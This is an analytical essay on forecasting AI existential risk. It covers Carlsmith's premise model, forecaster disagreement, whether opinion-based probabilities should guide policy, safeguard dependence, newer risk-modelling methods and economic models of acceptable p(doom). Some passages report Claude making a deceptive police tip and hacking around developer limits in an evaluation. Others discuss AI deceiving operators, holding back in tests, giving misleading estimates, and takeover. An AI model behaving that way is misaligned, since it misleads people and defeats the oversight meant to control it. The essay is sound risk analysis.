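Much of the disagreement concerned the period after 2030. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group an 88% chance, that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual work by 2100. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answer was 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 in the worried group.

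The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. This suggests that many sceptics had more doubt about how soon the danger would come than about whether it existed. One sceptic said their view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. The figures don't show that the groups agree about extinction in the long run, because they cover a broader set of outcomes than existential catastrophe.

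This gives timing a larger role than it had in Carlsmith's model, where Timelines covers only whether APS systems will be possible by 2070. Two people can agree that they will be and still disagree by centuries about when AI could overpower humanity. Rosenberg and colleagues also found disagreement about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. Alignment and correction therefore matter in their account too, but the study didn't measure how much of the gap each explains.

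The study also describes a difference in worldview between the sceptics and the worried group. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, one reader suggested that the worried group needed longer arguments because it was predicting a break with the past. Another replied that needing long arguments was no reason to trust them, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong. The study can't settle this disagreement, because it covered only one topic and chose its participants for their opposing views on it.

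### How the questions stood in late 2026

Most of the near-term questions run until 2030, but Anthropic's reports about Claude in 2026 are relevant to a few of them. The deception question can resolve "yes" in several ways, including if a leading company reports that its state-of-the-art system behaved deceptively. Claude Haiku 4.5's tip to the police, in which it said it recalled seeing someone, comes close to meeting that condition. A strict judge might object that Haiku is not Anthropic's most capable model, or that the tip didn't misrepresent the model's own intentions.

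The conditions of the power-seeking question are about half met. Its list of behaviours includes hacking and getting around a developer's limits, and Claude did both, although it had been told that the hacking was simulated. The question also requires the developer to try to disable or destroy the system, whereas Anthropic only cut off internet access for its evaluations. Neither incident would be enough for the evaluator question, which requires a conclusion that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. A "no" on that question is the outcome most likely to bring the groups' estimates closer together, but it can't come until the end of 2030, four years from now.

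Even when an event clearly happens, people may not react as they predicted. The experts said that if AI cut many people off from services, they would on average consider extinction 1.9 times as likely. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the interview study objected that such a warning could also frighten governments into acting, which would reduce the risk. Like Greenblatt's estimates for Plans A and D, value of information combines an event's effect with what it reveals about the world, so a high score isn't a reason to think that preventing the event would prevent a catastrophe.

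The two reports contain little evidence about real changes of mind. Six of the eleven worried participants lowered their estimates during the 2023 project, and three of them cited how governments or the public had responded to AI as a reason. One went from 60% to 30%. Yet the group's median scores for questions about regulation and international AI safety bodies were all below 1% of the maximum, so people may be poor at predicting what will persuade them.

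Two of the seven superforecasters who answered again in early 2024 had raised their estimates about fourfold, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues couldn't tell whether recent events or thinking through the scenarios had caused the increases. They proposed surveying the participants again once the 2030 questions resolve, which would test the predictions directly.

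## Whether rankings built on opinion should guide decisions

Most of the 2030 questions are still open, and some of Carlsmith's premises may never get a clear test. For now, anyone who uses a ranking of the premises is relying on untested opinions. Some critics think public policy should not use numbers based on such opinions at all.

### The sceptics' case

The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* asks what could justify a probability to someone who doubts it. Past cases sometimes can, as when insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Their choice of records makes only a modest difference. The nearest comparisons for AI are events such as animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, but we can't infer from them whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. A theory can also justify a probability.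 Astronomers can estimate the risk from huge asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can model how impacts become rarer as size increases. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI progress and governance.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade each other. Afterwards, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 still ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and the superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

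The essay argues that ordinary scores hardly penalise people who overestimate rare events, so a good track record may not tell us whom to believe. In its example, two forecasters know the true probability of everything, but one never gives an answer below 1%. Telling them apart reliably would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

Those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, most of them about fairly likely events. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand questions would be enough. So people could show skill at forecasting rare events, but a good record on rare wars or epidemics might not mean they can forecast AI takeover well.

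The essay objects only to using the estimates in public policy, where governments owe people an explanation for restricting what they do. It accepts that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, so the objection wouldn't apply to a charity using a ranking to divide its own research budget. The essay also claims that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One commenter pointed out that it's hard to be confident about that if nobody can estimate the risk.

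### How the objections affect rankings

The lack of past cases affects some premises more than others. Benchmarks and company revenues provide evidence about Timelines and Incentives, but nobody has observed a misaligned AI trying to disempower humanity. People can disagree more when evidence is scarce, so a premise can account for a large share of the spread mainly because we know little about it. This may partly explain Disempowerment's high share in the superforecasters' exercise.

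Track records are also harder to use for the later premises. On Carlsmith's numbers, there is only a 13.5% chance that the first four premises all come true by 2070, and unless they do, nobody can score a forecast about the fifth. It is also hard to tell from ordinary scores who is right about very low probabilities, and a single very low answer, such as Thorstad's, can decide a ranking.

The essay also warns that forecasters with little evidence may copy published estimates. Carlsmith's reviewers could see his estimates when they gave their own. Of the nine who answered every question, three also gave his 80% for Incentives, and none gave his 40% for Disempowerment. This could be a coincidence, but if they copied him, their agreement makes Incentives look more settled than it is.

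Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, instead criticizes models that treat safeguards as separate layers. The paper discusses a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which humanity survives if any one of four things happens: AI stops improving for technical reasons, people ban it, alignment works, or people detect and disable dangerous systems. If each has an even chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

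But some ways of detecting and disabling dangerous AI need help from aligned AI. Suppose half do. If alignment fails, those methods fail too, leaving oversight with only a 25% chance of working. This raises the risk to 9.4%. Grossi then allows for methods that depend on a ban, and the risk reaches 10.4%.

The first correction alone also changes the ranking. The four safeguards start out tied, but after the correction, adding 10 percentage points to alignment's chance of success cuts the risk by 20%, while adding the same amount to oversight's cuts it by only 13%. One objection is that the original 50% for oversight was already supposed to account for the failure of alignment. That is true, but it shows that a 50% chance means little when it stands for ignorance, because the answer depends on how finely the analyst divides the possibilities.

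Safeguards that nobody has thought of would affect the total more than the ranking. One more safeguard with an even chance of failing would lower the 6.25% to 3.1%, and four more would lower it to 0.4%. In either case, the order of the known safeguards would stay the same, provided the unknown ones work independently of them.

Grossi doubts that even known safeguards are independent. For example, an accident might frighten governments into banning AI research. If someone built a powerful system anyway, people might be less able to control it because the research had stopped. A swing calculation does not account for this kind of feedback.

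### When a ranking is more reliable than the total

Martin, Chrisman and Englander defended their 2023 model partly as a way to find where people disagree. They cited a dispute over old oil platforms off California, in which a decision model helped groups with opposing interests see which of their differences mattered and reach broad agreement. The example is encouraging, but nobody can measure Disempowerment the way engineers can price a platform's removal or biologists can count the fish around it. A model might show people exactly where they disagree without bringing them closer. In the 2023 study of sceptics and worried experts, the two groups understood each other well but barely converged.

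Bates wanted to use the rankings more practically, to direct research to the step that would tell us most about whether we live in a safe world. On this view, ignorance about a step is a reason to study it. But the argument works only if research can reduce that ignorance, and a step's large share of the spread doesn't show that research can.

A ranking can be sound even when the total is badly wrong. The sceptical essay suggests that estimates of AI risk are too high, partly because worried people are more likely to become forecasters or safety researchers. If everyone's answers to all six premises were 25% too high, correcting them would lower Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 1.3%, but the premises would keep the same order by swing and exactly the same shares of spread. If people overestimated only one premise, the ranking by swing could change too.

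The total also matters less to someone choosing between two projects than to someone deciding whether to act at all. Suppose one project would cut the probability of Alignment difficulty by a tenth, and another with the same cost would cut the probability of Disempowerment by a twentieth. In Carlsmith's model, the first project prevents twice as much risk whether the total is 5% or 0.005%. But a ranking of drivers doesn't show how much either project would achieve, because a premise may account for most of the disagreement even if nobody knows how to lower its probability.

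The September 2026 workshop paper *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* similarly counts it as a good sign when two models agree on which interventions are best, even if they disagree widely about expected damage. It adds that rough estimates may be enough for setting priorities, while enforcing a safety threshold may need cautious upper estimates. However, getting the same ranking of inputs when different people supply the numbers shows only that the model is internally coherent. The published data don't fully show even this consistency, since Alignment difficulty leads among all ten people in the reviewers' table, while Disempowerment leads in the superforecasters' exercise.

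A comment under the sceptical essay points out a problem with using these numbers to set budgets. The risk from asteroids is lower if we assume people would try to divert one, but that is no reason to stop preparing to do so. The superforecasters' 5% for Disempowerment presumably assumes people would work hard to regain control. If a government cut this work because 5% seemed low, it would weaken one of the reasons the estimate is low.

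### Whose estimates to trust

The sceptical essay recommends that anyone who does use these estimates prefer forecasting experts to AI experts, because past research found that specialists forecast worse than people trained in forecasting. But it says that this training, which works in fields such as geopolitics, can't produce good forecasts where there is little useful evidence. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* thought that good generalist forecasters could match specialists on some questions, but some doubted they could do so on questions that need new and highly technical knowledge.

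The essay treats forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores or economic effects, as more reliable, because success in forecasting earlier milestones is evidence that a forecaster will do well on later ones. But it is hard to choose a milestone that is both clear and important. When the essay appeared, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance that AI would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined this by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. The essay accepts the forecast but gives it little weight for policy.

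A good record of forecasting milestones would be directly relevant to Timelines, and a good record of forecasting AI spending or revenue would also be some evidence of good judgement about Incentives. Neither would test anyone's judgement about Alignment difficulty, High-impact failures, Disempowerment or Catastrophe.

A forecaster's record on milestones could still matter indirectly, because someone who underestimates how capable AI will become may also underestimate how hard it would be to stop. If that led the superforecasters to put Disempowerment at 5% instead of 10%, correcting it would double their total. But more capable AI could also help defenders, so a forecaster who had clearly underestimated progress might have put Disempowerment too high or too low.

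Estimates could also come from AI systems. Some researchers already use language models to simulate experts, because few people understand both AI and the specific danger being studied. According to the workshop paper, this is circular because the systems giving the estimates resemble the ones being assessed. A misaligned system might deliberately give misleading answers, so this method seems particularly poor for estimating Alignment difficulty.

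### What risk modellers now propose

Newer methods address some weaknesses of the older models, but none has yet produced a ranking for loss of control. The December 2025 paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes how to divide a scenario into how often its starting events occur, the probability that it runs to completion, and the harm that follows. Experts estimate how AI changes each part, and a Monte Carlo simulation combines their answers. Each run uses only one expert's answers, which avoids the mixing of opinions in Bates's simulation.

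The method could rank inputs by how much their uncertainty raises the upper estimate of risk, or by how much expert disagreement about them matters. But the researchers have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. They think it should also work for loss of control, although one step measures the risk without AI, and loss of control has no such baseline because the danger comes from AI itself.

They also expect that the most important input in a fuller model would be the chance that tests fail to reveal what an AI can do, either because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the AI held back. Carlsmith's model has no separate premise for this. Their claim is a prediction rather than a result, but it suggests that the main driver could be something the older rankings never measured.

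In one check of the method, the researchers altered three of the twelve probabilities they gave a cybersecurity expert, and the expert objected to all three. The check used only one reviewer, but it suggests that people who know the field can recognise a bad estimate. It would be hard to run the same check on Disempowerment, because nobody knows what a good estimate would be.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from methods used in the nuclear and aerospace industries. Assessors trace how a system's abilities, knowledge and access to tools could lead to harm in society. The hazards include systems that develop their own goals or deceive their operators, which the paper warns could lead to a loss of human control. The assessors then place the likelihood and severity of each risk in broad bands and record their assumptions. The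 resulting report card covers the size of the risks but does not rank the assumptions behind them.

Grouping the answers into broad bands would avoid false precision but remove most of the information in the reviewers' table. If each band covered a factor of ten, 58 of the 60 answers from Carlsmith and the nine reviewers would fall between 10% and 100%. The other two are both Thorstad's, so the ranking would depend entirely on one reviewer's answers.

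The workshop paper gives no ranking of its own and explains why one for loss of control would be hard to produce. Loss of control has no history of similar events to learn from, and no equivalent of the widely used catalogue of attack steps in cybersecurity. Analysts would also have to decide how the inputs are related, and the number of pairs that might be correlated rises from 15 with six premises to 45 with ten. The paper suggests building and comparing several imperfect models, and testing individual parts with randomised trials where possible.

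### How much risk to accept

A government deciding whether to allow advanced AI also has to know how much risk is acceptable. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a planner who wants the best outcome for humanity. Without an AI takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. With one, it may grow by 30% a year forever, but there is a probability p that everyone dies immediately. The planner is indifferent when

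(1 − p) × welfare with AI = welfare without AI

The answer depends heavily on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The discount rate measures how much less the planner cares about welfare further in the future. The table shows the highest p the planner would accept.

| Risk aversion | 30% growth, 3% discount rate | 5% growth, 3% discount rate | 30% growth, 1% discount rate | 30% growth, 5% discount rate |
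|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 8.7% | 69% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 0.11% | 0.22% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.00115% | 0.00055% | 0.00071% | 0.00127% |

Raising risk aversion from 1 to 2 lowers the acceptable risk by a factor of about 40,000 in the first column. Growth changes it by a factor of about five at most in this table, and the discount rate by a factor of about two. Discounting matters more if extinction is certain but delayed. With risk aversion at 1.5 and growth at 30%, the planner would accept extinction after 118 years at a 5% discount rate, but only after 613 years at a 1% rate.

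Risk aversion has such a large effect because any value above 1 puts a ceiling on welfare. At 1.5, no amount of consumption can give anyone more than 2 units of welfare a year. The published figures imply that Growiec and Prettner set today's consumption at about 47,000 times the minimum for survival, which already gives people 1.99 units. AI could therefore add at most about 0.01 units a year, while people could lose all 1.99 in a catastrophe. If today's consumption were only 20 times the minimum, the same formula would give an acceptable risk of 14% instead of 0.28%. The result therefore also depends heavily on the choice of minimum, which has nothing to do with AI.

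These choices can matter more than which risk estimate we believe. If we assume APS systems arrive by 2070, Carlsmith's product is 7.9% and the superforecasters' is 0.26%. With the table's 30% growth and 3% discount rate, the planner would accept both risks at a risk aversion of 1, only the superforecasters' at 1.5, and neither at 2. The comparison is rough, because Carlsmith's model includes catastrophes that people survive, and Growiec and Prettner's figure applies once AI has taken over the main decisions.

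The planner in this model may accept a risk and still give up a lot to remove it. With risk aversion at 1, the planner would accept a 45% chance of extinction if the only alternative were to do without AI. But if money could make AI safe, the same planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of extinction. Growiec and Prettner think most people's risk aversion is above 1, but they point out that the decision may fall to a few political leaders and company heads who are much more willing to gamble.
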